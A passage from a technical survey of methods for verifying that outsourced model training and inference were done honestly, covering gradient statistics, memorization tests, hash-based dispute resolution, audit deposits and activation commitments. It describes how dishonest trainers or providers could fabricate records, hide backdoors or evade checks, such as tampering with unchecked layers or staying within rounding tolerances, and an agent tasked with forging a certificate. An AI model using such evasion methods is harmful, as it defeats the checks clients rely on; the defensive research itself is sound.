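Liu and Sharma tested the software by giving a copy to a coding agent based on the AI model Kimi K3 and asking it to produce a false certificate. After eight hours it had not succeeded. They call this test minimal and say they did not carry out a full professional security audit. One failed attempt by one agent is weak evidence of what a company with skilled engineers and a strong motive could do. If the program ran inside a secure enclave, the verifier could rely on the chip's maker instead of on scrambled code.

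### Gradient statistics in SciCheck

A verifier could also check whether the training record looks normal. In SciCheck, Nguyen and colleagues' system for checking scientific results, the trainer reports 15 or 16 numbers per step, including the loss, the length of the gradient, the size of the weight update, the share of gradient entries above zero and one figure for each layer. The verifier trains a reference model with the same settings on a smaller part of the data and compares the trainer's numbers with its own. It then replays random segments.

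One of the statistics measures how far the entries of a gradient agree with one another. If ḡ is their mean and σ their standard deviation, this effective signal is

η = ḡ² / (ḡ² + σ²)

It equals 1 if all entries are the same and 0 if they cancel out. The denominator is the average of the squared entries.

Now suppose a saboteur flips the sign of each entry with probability s. An entry g keeps its value with probability 1 − s and becomes −g with probability s, so on average it becomes

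(1 − s)g − sg = (1 − 2s)g

The mean of the whole gradient therefore shrinks to about (1 − 2s)ḡ. Flipping a sign does not change a square, so the bottom line of the formula stays the same. The top line contains the square of the mean, which gives

η′ ≈ (1 − 2s)² η

Flipping 10% of the signs cuts the signal to 64% of its honest value. Flipping 30% cuts it to 16%, and flipping half removes it almost entirely.

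Nguyen and colleagues reject a run if its average signal is less than 40% of the verifier's. According to the formula, this should catch a saboteur who flips more than about 14% to 18% of the signs, depending on the model type. In the experiments, the check caught every run with 30% or 50% of the signs flipped. At 10%, it caught none on two of the three model types and 29% on the third. A verifier can use the formula to set the threshold based on the weakest sabotage it needs to catch.

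### Fabricated runs that look honest

The trainer computes the statistics, so a dishonest trainer can invent them. In the main test, the trainer did only the first part of the training, then copied the statistics from its last genuine epoch and added a little noise. Nguyen and colleagues tried three anomaly detectors on these runs. Given a random fabricated run and a random honest one, the detectors rated the fabricated run as more suspicious at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A separate check for repeated statistics never rejected a run, because the added noise hid the repetition.

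Replay did catch fabrication, at rates close to those the detection formula predicts.

| Share of the run fabricated | Runs that passed ten replays | Formula's upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% to 49% | 35% |
| 30% | 2% to 4% | 3% |
| 50% | 0% | 0.1% |

The 49% comes from 22 of 45 runs of one type of model. In 21 of them, none of the ten replays happened to land on a fabricated segment. When 10% of segments are fabricated, a 95% chance of catching it requires 29 replays, which would take one to four seconds for these small models. A single tampered segment is much harder to find, and ten replays have only a 1.5% to 12% chance of catching it.

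The statistics added little to replay in these experiments. Sign flips and poisoned labels affected every step, so any replayed segment exposed them, including the weak sign flips that the signal check had missed. Replay alone did as well as the full system on two types of model and slightly better on the third, where the signal check rejected some honest runs.

The statistics were a poor substitute for replay. Nguyen and colleagues scored the checks with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a check catches more dishonest runs and rejects fewer honest ones. The best combination of statistics scored 0.43 to 0.61 after tuning, compared with 0.40 for rejecting every run. The full system with replay scored 0.91 to 0.98.

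The reference run also makes the statistical check take far longer than the replays, and brings total verification time to 1.5 to 2.3 times that of retraining. For one model of 300,000 parameters, retraining took 24.8 seconds and verification took 51.6 seconds, including 0.38 seconds for the ten replays. A verifier can reuse the reference run if many trainers use the same settings, and the experiments used each one to judge 60 runs. A client with a single fine-tuning job would need a full reference run for that job alone.

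The models had 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, so the largest was about 4,000 times smaller than Liu and Sharma's. A reference run for a large language model would need as much computing as the original training, and few verifiers could pay for that.

Gradient statistics might be more useful if the verifier recomputed them for the replayed segments and compared them with the trainer's report, as Nguyen and colleagues propose. A trainer who made up the statistics would then risk being caught at every replay. *OVIG*, in which a committee reruns stretches of training on its own devices, also relies on gradient signals.

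### Tests of loss and memorization

Choi and colleagues took a different approach in 2023. Their verifier receives the checkpoints and the training data and measures the model's loss directly, so the trainer cannot simply invent the figures. The tests use the fact that a model fits the examples it has just seen unusually well. For an example d and a checkpoint W, they define memorization as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d

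A positive value means the model predicts d better than it predicts comparable text it never trained on. In an honest run, memorization of a segment's data rises sharply at the checkpoint just after that segment and then gradually fades.

They tested this on the GPT-2 run from the previous section, which covered about 8.8 billion tokens of web text. For each segment, the verifier measures the loss on 1% of the segment's examples before and after training, and on equally large samples of held-out data and of the whole training set. Computing a loss takes about a third of the compute of a training step, so these four sets of measurements take 4 × 1% × ⅓, or about 1.3% of the compute used for training.

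*The Null Is the Hard Part* (2026) notes that tests comparing suspected training data with held-out data are fair only if the split between the two is random. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) explains that the more common tests, which guess from a finished model whether it trained on certain data, cannot serve as proof because nobody can show how often they would wrongly flag an honest developer. Choi and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing the held-out examples with the seed derived from the dataset's hash, so the trainer cannot pick convenient ones.

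The tests worked well against invented checkpoints. When Choi and colleagues created false checkpoints by interpolating linearly between two genuine ones, the loss on held-out data looked smooth, but the usual peak in memorization was missing. When they joined the first half of one run to the second half of another, the weights jumped at the join, and the later checkpoints showed no memorization of the data from before it. A forger could restore the peaks by briefly training each false checkpoint on the declared data. Choi and colleagues expect this to cause unusually large changes in the weights, but they did not test it.

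Another test estimates how much of the declared data the trainer left out. The verifier measures how much the model's memorization of each example grew during the segment, and sets a threshold that 10% of held-out examples fall below. Suppose that only 1% of the examples in an honest segment fall below it. If the trainer secretly skips half the segment's examples, about 5.5% of them all will fall below it, because the skipped half behaves like held-out examples (10%) and the other half like trained ones (1%). Dividing 5.5% by 10% gives 0.55, an upper estimate of the share that the trainer skipped. In the GPT-2 runs, the test could distinguish a segment missing 5% of its data from a complete one. It also worked on models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, but its estimates were much too high for one with 70 million.

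### Why added data escapes these tests

The verifier can test memorization only for examples it knows about, so if the trainer uses all the declared data and adds some of its own, the declared examples still show the normal pattern. Choi and colleagues found no visible effect in the memorization test even when they added 50% more web text to a segment.

The weights moved unusually far in the segments with added data, so the verifier would know to replay them. This signal disappears if the trainer leaves out some declared data to make room for the additions, but the test for missing data can then detect the gap. It also disappears if the trainer adds data to every segment, so the full protocol replays some random segments as well as the suspicious ones. A single replay covers 1,000 steps, or 5.6% of the GPT-2 run, and takes about four times as much compute as all the light tests together.

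Choi and colleagues acknowledged that even the whole protocol would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. Liu and Sharma later ran the statistical tests on training with added data and confirmed that the tests do not detect it reliably. Their comparison favours their own system, because they seem to have run the tests without the replays that Choi and colleagues intended to accompany them.

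*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* recommends that data owners plant a randomly chosen marker in a text before publishing it. If a model later responds differently to that marker than to others the owner was equally likely to choose, this is sound evidence that it trained on the text. This can reveal undeclared use of one owner's data, but a verifier cannot plant markers in data that a dishonest trainer wrote or collected in secret.

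### Light checks compared

The table shows what each light check can detect before anyone replays a step. "Replay needed" means the light check alone would miss the deviation.

| Deviation | Weight fingerprints (Liu and Sharma) | Gradient limit (Ge and colleagues) | Gradient statistics (Nguyen and colleagues) | Loss and memorization (Choi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped training | Replay needed | Replay needed | Replay needed if the trainer copies genuine statistics | Detects gaps of 5% of a segment on GPT-2 |
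| Invented or joined checkpoints | Replay needed | Does not arise, because the enclave holds the weights | Replay needed if the trainer copies genuine statistics | Detects those tested |
| Undeclared extra data | Replay needed | Limits the effect of each step | Not tested | Replay needed; large additions leave a jump in the weights |
| Flipped gradient signs | Replay needed | Replay needed, because flipping does not change the length | Detects flips above about 14% to 18% if the trainer reports honestly | Not tested |
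| Edit between recorded steps | Detects it if the sealed program is secure | Does not arise, because the enclave holds the weights | Not tested | Misses small edits |
| Edit inside a recorded step | Replay needed; one random weight may be the only clue | Does not arise, because the enclave applies the update | Not tested | Misses small edits |

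## Accepting a run unless someone challenges it

Light checks miss many kinds of tampering that only replay can expose, so somebody has to decide when to replay and who pays for it. In optimistic verification, the client accepts the trainer's result by default, and replay happens only if someone disputes it before a deadline. If nobody does, the trainer's only extra work is to save and hash some checkpoints.

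*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts this idea to neural networks from earlier methods for ordinary computer programs. Most of the team works at Gensyn, which later trained OPEN-1B. In their system, the client gives the same job to two or more trainers and accepts the result if they all agree. If they disagree, a referee with little computing power works out who is wrong. The client can act as referee.

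### Finding the first disagreement

If two trainers start with the same weights and finish with different ones, there is a first step where their recorded results differ. Both agree on the state before that step, so at most one of their results for it can be right. The referee needs to check only that step, however long the run was.

Comparing hashes from every step would show directly where the two runs first differ, but hashing takes time. Arun and colleagues needed about 15 seconds to hash the weights and optimizer state of a model with 8 billion parameters. The trainers therefore save and hash checkpoints at wide intervals and send the hashes to the referee, who looks for the first checkpoint where the hashes differ. Both trainers rerun the segment before that checkpoint, saving more often, and send the new hashes. They repeat this until neighbouring checkpoints are one step apart.

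Suppose a run has 1,000,000 steps and each trainer records 100 checkpoints per round.

| Round | What the referee compares | Steps between checkpoints | Steps each trainer reruns first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whole run | 10,000 | None |
| 2 | The first segment that differs | 100 | 10,000 |
| 3 | The first shorter segment that differs | 1 | 100 |

Three rounds are enough to find one step in a million, and each trainer reruns 10,100 steps, or about 1% of the run. Halving the range each time would take 20 rounds.

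With N checkpoints per round, a trainer reruns about 1/N + 1/N² + 1/N³ + … = 1/(N − 1) of the run. Using 20 checkpoints instead of 100 increases the rerun from 1% to about 5%, and the search takes five rounds, but the trainer stores only a fifth as much. For a model with 8 billion parameters at four bytes each, 20 copies of the weights take 640 GB and 100 copies take 3.2 TB. Also saving AdamW's two averages triples both figures. A trainer that expects few disputes will prefer fewer checkpoints, because every run needs the storage but the longer rerun happens only after a challenge.

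Choi and colleagues' verifier also narrows a long segment by asking for finer checkpoints, but it has to guess which segment to check. Here the referee can use a second complete run to find where to look.

### From one step to one operation

Even one step may be too big for the referee's hardware, as it was for AFTUNE's enclave. Arun and colleagues therefore treat a step as a fixed sequence of operations, such as matrix multiplications, that covers the forward pass, the backward pass and the update. Each trainer hashes the inputs and outputs of every operation, and the referee finds the first operation where the two records differ. What the referee does next depends on the difference:

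- If the trainers list different operations, the referee looks up the agreed design of the model.
- If the inputs differ, the referee traces them to their source. Both trainers already agree on the starting checkpoint and on every earlier operation, so only one of the two inputs can match.
- If the inputs match but the outputs differ, the referee asks for the inputs and carries out the operation itself.

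The referee has to redo training arithmetic only in the last case. Arun and colleagues estimate that one operation takes about a hundredth of the computing needed to run the model. The referee can split a large matrix product into pieces that need only tens of megabytes of memory.

To stop a trainer from changing its claims between the two stages of the search, the hash of each checkpoint is the root of a Merkle tree built from the operation records of the step before it.

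Gensyn's *Verde*, a short introduction on the company's website, suggests that the referee could also be a jury of verifiers or a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain). In the research paper, Arun and colleagues leave the smart-contract version to future work because Ethereum's contracts have no built-in floating-point arithmetic.

### Who recomputes the run

The search saves work for the referee but not for the challenger. To notice that a final model is wrong, someone must already have repeated the full training run correctly. Verde therefore takes at least twice as much computation as an unverified run.

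In return, it checks every step. A single false step changes the hash of the final model and starts a dispute, whereas a small spot check would probably miss it. A challenger could save work by replaying only a sample of segments and starting the search inside one that fails, but would then usually miss a single false step.

The guarantee holds only if at least one trainer is honest, in which case the referee will accept that trainer's result. If all the trainers are dishonest and disagree, the referee rejects all but one and accepts the remaining trainer's false model. If they agree on a false model, no dispute begins. The trainers must therefore be independent, and Arun and colleagues warn that firms using the same data centre might share faults as well as motives. They leave open how to pay trainers for the duplicate work and for taking part in disputes.

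*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes an earlier version in which the client hires only one trainer. If the client later becomes suspicious, it asks an auditor to repeat the training and challenge the trainer. The trainer and auditor find the disputed stretch by repeatedly halving the range, and a judge who can redo only a short piece of training decides between them. The judge can penalize the trainer for false work or the auditor for a false alarm. A trainer who refuses to reveal part of its record in time fails the audit.

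Accepting a run by default takes much less compute than Verde as long as nobody challenges the run. But it is weak against backdoors, because a client who doesn't notice a well-hidden backdoor has no reason to call an auditor. A company that keeps its model secret will also accept only auditors it trusts with the weights.

### Why the hashes must match exactly

A hash-based search needs honest runs to agree bit for bit. If honest trainers on different chips rounded differently, their hashes would not match and every job would end in a dispute. A referee on another chip might contradict both sides. AFTUNE handles rounding with a tolerance, but a tolerance can't be applied to hashes because they don't show how far apart two sets of weights are.

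Srivastava and colleagues achieved this by having the trainer keep a log of rounding decisions. Both sides calculate in 64 bits and round each layer's result to 32. Chips usually disagree only in the last few digits, so rounding normally removes the difference. It fails when a value lies close to the point where rounding switches from down to up.

The same thing happens when rounding to whole numbers. If the trainer gets 2.4999 and the auditor gets 2.5001, one rounds to 2 and the other to 3. To prevent this, the trainer logs "down", and the auditor rounds down too. But the auditor shouldn't copy the trainer's rounding direction for every value. If the trainer gets 3.0001 and the auditor gets 2.9999, both should round to 3, but a logged "down" would take the auditor to 2. So the trainer logs a direction only for values far enough from the rounded result, and marks the others "ignore".

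With this log, training runs on three types of Nvidia chip produced identical weights for GPT-2 with 117 million parameters and for an image model with 23 million. In an average GPT-2 step, the auditor had to use the log to correct only about 21 values out of roughly 92 million entries.

Storage is the main obstacle to using this method on larger jobs. The GPT-2 log took 20 MB per step, but each batch held only 512 tokens. If the log grows in proportion to the number of tokens, the batches of 491,520 tokens that Choi and colleagues used would need about 19 GB per step.

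A dishonest trainer that knows which chip the auditor uses could choose some rounding directions to its own advantage. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this gives the trainer little control, because it still has to use the agreed data and settings, and rounding changed the model less than reordering the data did. They leave open exactly what such a trainer could achieve.

### Fixing the order of the arithmetic

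Arun and colleagues avoid the log by making every chip add numbers in the same order. Their software library, RepOps, lets a chip work on many entries of a matrix product at once but adds the terms of each entry in a fixed sequence. Chips that follow the same standard for 32-bit numbers then get the same result. This slows training because the chip can't split up each sum in the fastest way.

| Method | Model and task | Chip | Extra time | Extra storage |
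|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding log | GPT-2, fine-tuning, and ResNet-50, full training | Older Nvidia chips | 20% to 40% for the trainer, 30% to 70% for the auditor | 20 MB per step for GPT-2, 96 MB for ResNet-50 |
| Fixed order | Llama, 1 billion parameters, full training | A100, 40 GB | 67% | None |
| Fixed order | The same | T4, 16 GB | 374% | None |
| Fixed order | DistilBERT, 66 million parameters, full training | A100, 40 GB | 312% | None |
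| Fixed order | Llama, 8 billion parameters, LoRA | A100, 80 GB | 126% | None |
| Fixed order | Llama, 8 billion parameters, inference | A100, 80 GB | 98% | None |

The rounding log probably slows training by more than the 20% to 40% that Srivastava and colleagues report. They give a training time of 11 seconds for one GPT-2 step with the log, which is very slow for 512 tokens. The training they compared against therefore probably already used 64-bit numbers, which many graphics chips handle much more slowly than 32-bit ones.

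When RepOps adds 67% to training time, two trainers using it need about 3.3 times as much computing in total as one ordinary run. For LoRA on the larger Llama model, they need 4.5 times as much. This is a lot of computing for a routine job, but far less than zero-knowledge proofs require.

The 2025 version of RepOps supports only 32-bit numbers and one GPU per trainer. Developers usually train large models in faster 16-bit formats, so switching to RepOps would slow them down by more than the table shows. They also use many GPUs, which would also have to combine their gradients in a fixed order. Arun and colleagues expected the same principle to work across multiple GPUs but had not built a version that does this.

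### Random audits backed by deposits

A client who doesn't want to pay for a second full run can accept results by default and replay a few random segments. These audits can miss tampering, so the trainer pays a deposit in advance and loses it if an audit fails. This deters cheating as long as a trainer who cheats should expect to lose more than it gains.

Let P be the probability of detection, D the deposit and G the gain from cheating. A cheater who escapes keeps G, and one who is caught gains nothing and loses D. On average, the cheater makes

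(1 − P)·G − P·D

This is negative, and cheating doesn't pay, if

P·D > (1 − P)·G

The deposit must therefore be larger than G·(1 − P)/P. P depends on both the audit rate and how many segments the trainer tampers with.

| Audit rate | Smallest deposit for 1 tampered segment | For 10 tampered segments | For 100 tampered segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 × the gain | 0.5 × the gain | Almost nothing |
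| 5% | 19 × the gain | 1.5 × the gain | Under 0.01 × the gain |
| 1% | 99 × the gain | 9.5 × the gain | 0.6 × the gain |

If the trainer cheats to save computing, it keeps that gain even when caught, because it has already skipped the work. The condition then becomes P·D > G. For one tampered segment and a 5% audit rate, this raises the smallest deposit from 19 to 20 times the gain.

Honest trainers can lose their deposits as well, if the verifier mistakes a rounding difference for cheating. *OVIG* includes this risk in its calculation. Let R be the payment for the job, F the probability that an honest job fails its audit, S the computing cost that a cheater saves, and V any private benefit from an undetected change to the model. Compared with an honest trainer, a cheater is more likely by P − F to lose both the payment and the deposit. In return it saves S, and with probability 1 − P it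 also gets V. Honesty pays better if

(P − F)·(R + D) > S + (1 − P)·V

If P is no greater than F, no deposit can make honesty the better choice. Even when P is greater, a large deposit means honest trainers lose more each time their work is wrongly rejected. With a deposit of $10,000 and a 0.5% risk of false rejection, an honest trainer expects to lose $50 of its deposit per job, plus 0.5% of its pay, so it will either charge more or turn the job down.

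### OVIG's audit rates and deposits

In OVIG, a committee replays random segments and compares gradients instead of requiring exact agreement. For each segment, it calculates one gradient from the replayed final weights and another from the final weights the trainer recorded, using the same batch. It then checks whether the differences between the two gradients stay within set limits. To leave a margin, these limits are three times the largest differences measured beforehand in honest runs, which used ten types of GPU from Nvidia and AMD.

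The cost study covers a run of 1,000,000 steps that fine-tunes about 25 million parameters of a 4-billion-parameter model. The run has 500 segments of 2,000 steps, and five committee members replay each chosen segment.

| Audit rate | Segments checked | Extra computing | Deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5 | 3.1% | $2,436 |
| 5% | 25 | 14.3% | $493 |
| 10% | 50 | 28.4% | $256 |
| 15% | 75 | 42.4% | $181 |

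*OVIG* recommends auditing 5% or 10% of segments. Long segments reduce the computing and storage needed. With a checkpoint at every step, a 5% audit would raise total computing to 16 times that of an unverified run, and the evidence would take up about 91 TiB instead of 46 GiB.

Apart from the committee's fee, each deposit equals about $24 divided by the audit rate. The deposits therefore seem to be calculated for a trainer who gains about $24 by tampering with one segment. They also seem to leave out false rejections. The full condition requires subtracting the assumed 0.5% false rejection rate from the audit rate, which would double the deposit at a 1% audit rate and raise it by about a tenth at 5%.

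The 0.5% may be too low. In tests without the safety margin, up to 0.43% of honest steps fell outside the limits. But 0.5% is supposed to be the chance that a whole job fails, and a job fails if any of its audited segments does. To stay within 0.5% over 25 audits, each segment could have only about a 0.02% chance of false rejection. With the margin, most tests rejected no honest segments, but limits measured on a mathematics dataset rejected 1.1% of honest segments from a general dataset. At that rate, if rejections are independent, an honest trainer would lose its deposit on about 24% of jobs at a 5% audit rate and 42% at 10%. The limits therefore need recalibrating when the data change much.

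In the main tests, the committee's check rejected every false segment and no honest ones. Each test had 200 false segments out of 1,000, and the attacks included leaving out a tenth of each batch, reusing old gradients, secretly lowering the precision and altering the inputs. This detection rate applies only to segments that the committee replays.

Another experiment addresses the worry that a trainer could hide a backdoor by spreading small pushes over many segments. An attacker who knew the limits pushed the model towards chosen wrong answers at each of 100 steps, as hard as the limits allowed. None of the 100 targeted predictions changed to the wrong answer, compared with 86 when there were no limits, even though the attacker had picked the predictions that were easiest to change. Over the 100 steps, the attack typically closed only about 0.0014% of the gap between the right answer and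 the wrong one. If the effect grew in proportion to the number of steps, a million steps would close about 14% of it. This is encouraging, but nobody has tested such a long attack, and OVIG doesn't cover attacks on the optimizer state.

### Auditing trainers who keep their data private

*OPFL* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to federated learning, in which many participants, such as hospitals, each train on their own data and send only gradients to a central server. The verifier can't ask for the data, so a committee replays the chosen steps with secure multi-party computation. This method splits the data into random-looking shares on several computers, which calculate together without any of them seeing the data. This computation is slow, so checking fewer steps saves a lot of time.

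The cost estimate is for five participants training a tiny image model of 62,000 parameters over 1,000 rounds. The deposits are calculated for a participant who skips 100 of its 1,000 rounds. They allow for a 1% chance of false rejection and include a 10% margin.

| Audit rate | Time to verify and combine gradients | Chance of catching the participant | Deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 1,920 s | 100% | None |
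| 10% | 192 s | over 99.99% | 1.11 × the gain |
| 5% | 96 s | 99.4% | 1.12 × the gain |
| 1% | 19 s | 63% | 1.76 × the gain |

A 1% audit rate looks worthwhile here because the participant cheats in a hundred rounds. If it cheats in only one round, the same formula gives a deposit of 12 times the gain at a 10% audit rate and 27.5 times at 5%. At 1%, the chance of catching the cheat equals the chance of wrongly rejecting an honest participant, so no deposit is large enough. The timings exclude communication between the computers, which might be substantial in practice.

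Su and colleagues also show that limits calibrated on too few steps can reject honest participants' work. On a language model with 110 million parameters, limits based on 20 honest steps rejected 32% of honest steps when the texts were longer than those used for calibration. Limits based on 50 steps rejected 4%. Limits based on 100 steps rejected none in any of the four settings tested, which included a different dataset and a different GPU.

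### Making sure that verifiers do the checks

If almost every trainer is honest, a lazy verifier can approve everything without checking and seldom be wrong. Trainers who notice this can then cheat safely. *SEDULity* (Cao, Doger and Ulukus, 2025) addresses this problem for a proposed blockchain whose members train models instead of solving the otherwise useless puzzles that secure Bitcoin. Each member pays a deposit, and the network randomly assigns members to train or verify.

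For each segment, the trainer secretly chooses a flag of 0, 1 or 2, usually 0. The flag changes the random seed and therefore the order of the data. A verifier has to replay the segment to find out which flag the trainer used, and it earns a bonus for correctly reporting a 1 or 2. The trainer commits to its flags before verification and reveals them afterwards. Verifiers that reported the wrong flag face a penalty.

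The flags make the checks somewhat less reliable. A verifier tries 0 first and then one of the other two. If neither reproduces the record, it assumes that the trainer used the remaining flag and doesn't test it. As a result, a check on a false segment might expose it only half the time. Cao and colleagues prove that with n checks per job, where n is at least 2, a fine of

1 / (2ⁿ − 1)

of the payment is still enough to make full honesty the most profitable choice, provided that honest work makes a profit. Two checks require a fine of a third of the payment, and five checks require about 3%. If every check on a false segment exposed it, losing the payment would be enough without any fine.

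A few checks are enough to deter a trainer who skips work to save money, because it gains only in proportion to what it skips. If it skips half of the segments, it passes two fully reliable checks a quarter of the time. It then does half the work for a quarter of the expected pay, so it earns less per hour than an honest trainer.

This reasoning doesn't apply to a single valuable change. In a job of 1,000 segments, the number in Cao and colleagues' simulation, five checks have a 0.5% chance of including the one false segment, and checking that segment may expose it only half the time. The chance of detection would then be 0.25%, so the simple rule above would require a deposit of about 400 times the gain. Their simulation of 1,000 members used no real models, so it tests the incentives but not the replay. They also assume that replay is exact, and think members could achieve this by using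 the same software or by comparing only the leading digits. Comparing leading digits can still fail when two honest values fall on either side of a rounding boundary.

### Cheats who don't mind losing the money

A fine does little to deter someone who wants a backdoor more than the money. If a backdoor is worth $1 million to an attacker who needs to tamper with only one segment, deterring them with a 5% audit rate requires a deposit of more than $19 million. With a 0.5% risk of false rejection, an honest trainer would lose an average of about $95,000 per job. Few trainers could put up such a deposit, and an intelligence service might be willing to lose it anyway.

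The deposit schemes only partly solve this problem. OVIG's formula includes the private benefit V, so the model's owner can raise the deposit to match it, but has to guess what the backdoor is worth to the attacker. *OVIG* also states that its security depends on trainers acting out of economic self-interest. Su and colleagues accept that benefits beyond saved computing are hard to measure, and suggest a cautious deposit based on the expected value of an attack. Cao and colleagues' theorem has no term for such a benefit, so it doesn't cover this kind of attacker.

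Under Srivastava and colleagues' scheme, the client can reject the model or take the trainer to court only if someone first asks for an audit. Verde protects best against an attacker who ignores fines because it doesn't rely on deterrence. The client compares complete runs before accepting a model, so the attacker can't get an altered model accepted unless every trainer on the job is dishonest.

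## Checking inference, in service and inside reinforcement learning

Even if a client verifies every step of a fine-tuning job, the provider can answer its queries with a different model. If the provider keeps the weights, the client sees only the returned text. Jin and colleagues describe a provider that serves the base model or a smaller imitation of the fine-tuned one, returns stored answers to common questions, or edits answers to steer the client's decisions. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) also describes less visible changes, such as running the model at lower numerical precision or adding hidden instructions to the prompt.

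The hashes of the final weights link training to inference. In AFTUNE, Jin and colleagues' system, the provider commits to these hashes when training ends, and replaying the training links them to the base model and the data. To audit an answer, an enclave loads a block of layers, compares their weights with the committed hashes and recomputes their outputs for the request. If the provider had used different weights, the intermediate values would differ. The inference check can't detect problems that the training audit missed. If nobody replayed the segment where the trainer planted a backdoor, the check would confirm only that the answer came from the backdoored model.

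### Every answer, a sample of answers, or part of each

Separate inference requests don't build on one another as training steps do, so a verifier can check any answer without having checked the ones before it. A client can check just the answer it is about to rely on.

As in training, random checks catch routine cheating much more easily than a single forgery. If a provider uses a cheaper model for 1% of requests, 299 random checks have a 95% chance of catching at least one of them. A verifier can also check every answer by recomputing only part of the work behind it, such as a few layers.

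The provider has to record evidence for every answer, because it must not know in advance which ones the verifier will check. Recording therefore slows every answer, while the verifier recomputes only a sample. An audit that takes half a minute may be fine for one answer in ten thousand, but recording can't take that long. Zero-knowledge proofs are far too slow for either purpose. Ong and colleagues calculate that proving a 2,000-token answer from a 13-billion-parameter model with zkLLM would take about 23 days.

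AFTUNE's recording increased response time by 7% to 15% for Qwen3-14B and by 4% to 14% for Llama-3.1-8B. The enclave then took 6 to 27 seconds to audit a request, roughly 20 to 80 times as long as it took to answer it. As in training, larger blocks made recording faster but audits slower.

The provider also had to store 0.8 to 3.8 MB per request, and these requests seem to have been short. If the provider stored the values as 16-bit numbers, the figures for Qwen3-14B correspond to about 30 tokens. At that rate, a 1,000-token answer would need roughly 30 to 110 MB, which is a lot for a busy service.

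### Rounding errors that can hide a changed answer

Jin and colleagues also tested whether a provider could tamper with an answer while staying within AFTUNE's tolerance. They let the attacker alter the activations (the intermediate values that pass between layers) at every block boundary, and searched for the smallest changes that would make the model give a wrong answer or one the attacker chose.

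In bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, many of these changes were about as small as ordinary rounding errors. A tolerance loose enough to accept honest answers would therefore also accept some forged ones. The later layers were the most vulnerable, because changes there pass through less of the model before reaching the output.

Switching to the 32-bit format float32 reduced the rounding errors by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, to well below the smallest successful attack. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend float32 as the minimum for verified inference. They used bfloat16 by default, so the 4% to 15% overhead probably doesn't include the effect of switching to float32, which doubles the memory needed for the weights.

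Jin and colleagues also point out that the attack is hard to carry out in a live service, because the provider would have to solve an optimization problem for each request before the client noticed a delay. They don't treat this difficulty as a guarantee against the attack, and a provider handling overnight jobs would have much more time.

### TOPLOC: a compact record of the final activations

TOPLOC needs far less storage because it records only activations from the last layer, which the model uses to compute the next token's probabilities. Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 of these activations per token, and TOPLOC keeps the 128 largest, once every 32 tokens.

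Rounding affects large values less than small ones. Ong and colleagues compared the original and recomputed values by their exponents, which give each number's rough size. The exponents matched exactly for 99.5% of the 128 largest values, compared with 91.5% of all 4,096.

Storing each value with its position would take 768 bytes. TOPLOC instead stores a polynomial that passes through all 128 points. These points determine the polynomial's 128 coefficients, just as two points determine a line. Each coefficient takes two bytes, and a number needed to decode the positions takes two more, so the record takes 258 bytes, or about 8 bytes per token of the answer.

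The verifier runs the same model on the finished text and compares its own largest values with those in the record. In bfloat16, up to 38 of the 128 exponents may differ, and the remaining digits must be close on average. This check is much faster than generating the text because the verifier already has all the tokens and can process them together. A model generates text one token at a time and has to read its weights from memory again for each one.

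In Ong and colleagues' tests on three open models, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or precision and rejected no honest answers, and it tolerated differences between types of GPU. But a provider could tamper with earlier layers in ways that leave the largest final values almost unchanged. Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues designed such attacks in *TensorCommitments* (2026), and TOPLOC's overall detection rate in their tests was 83%. The rate was 62% when the provider approximated part of the model with 4-bit numbers. TOPLOC still detected nearly all attacks taken from Ong and colleagues' tests, such as a hidden instruction to "always praise tacos".

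### TensorCommitments: checking selected layers

Baser and colleagues' alternative lets a verifier without a GPU check the model's internal activations. The provider arranges the activations from every layer in a grid and finds a polynomial that equals the activation at each grid point. The provider commits to this polynomial before the verifier chooses what to check.

A short proof can then confirm the value at any point. If f(2) = 5, then f(x) − 5 divides evenly by x − 2. For example, if f(x) = x² + 1, the result is x + 2. If the provider claimed that f(2) = 6, dividing f(x) − 6 by x − 2 would leave a remainder. The provider sends a commitment to the result of the division, and the verifier checks it using public parameters that contain a disguised secret point. Anyone who knew that point could forge proofs, so the scheme depends on an honest one-time setup.

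The actual polynomials have several variables, which makes them much faster to find. For 4,096 values, using two variables instead of one cut the time from 4.1 seconds to 0.125 seconds.

The verifier chooses some layers, asks for a few of their outputs and the inputs behind them, and recomputes those outputs from the weights. For a LLaMA2-13B answer that took 10.2 seconds to generate, the commitment and proofs took the provider another 99 milliseconds (0.97% of the generation time), and verification took 12 milliseconds. In the same comparison, TOPLOC took the provider 141 milliseconds and the verifier 81 milliseconds, with 71 GB of GPU memory. On three newer models with 9 to 14 billion parameters, the provider's overhead stayed below 1%.

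TensorCommitments detected 96% of the attacks in Baser and colleagues' main comparison. They designed some of these attacks to exploit TOPLOC's reliance on the last layer, so the comparison favours TensorCommitments, their own system. The verifier needs the model's weights, which a client of a closed model doesn't have.

The detection rate depends on which layers the verifier checks. Baser and colleagues rank layers by their likely influence on the output and check the most influential ones. A provider who knows this rule can tamper with the other layers without being caught, so Baser and colleagues also tested checking a mix of top-ranked and randomly chosen layers.

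| Share of audits that use the ranked layers | Undetected attacks that changed the output | All undetected attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.6% | 19.8% |
| 25% | 6.8% | 22.9% |
| 50% | 5.4% | 35.1% |
| 75% | 4.2% | 62.7% |
| 100% | 4.0% | 100% |

Always checking the ranked layers minimizes harmful misses, but it lets a provider skip work in the other layers every time, as long as the answers stay the same. A client paying for the full computation would want more random checks. Using the ranked layers in a quarter of audits looks like a good compromise, because it cuts harmful misses by about a third and raises total misses only slightly.

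### EigenAI: repeatable answers and challenges

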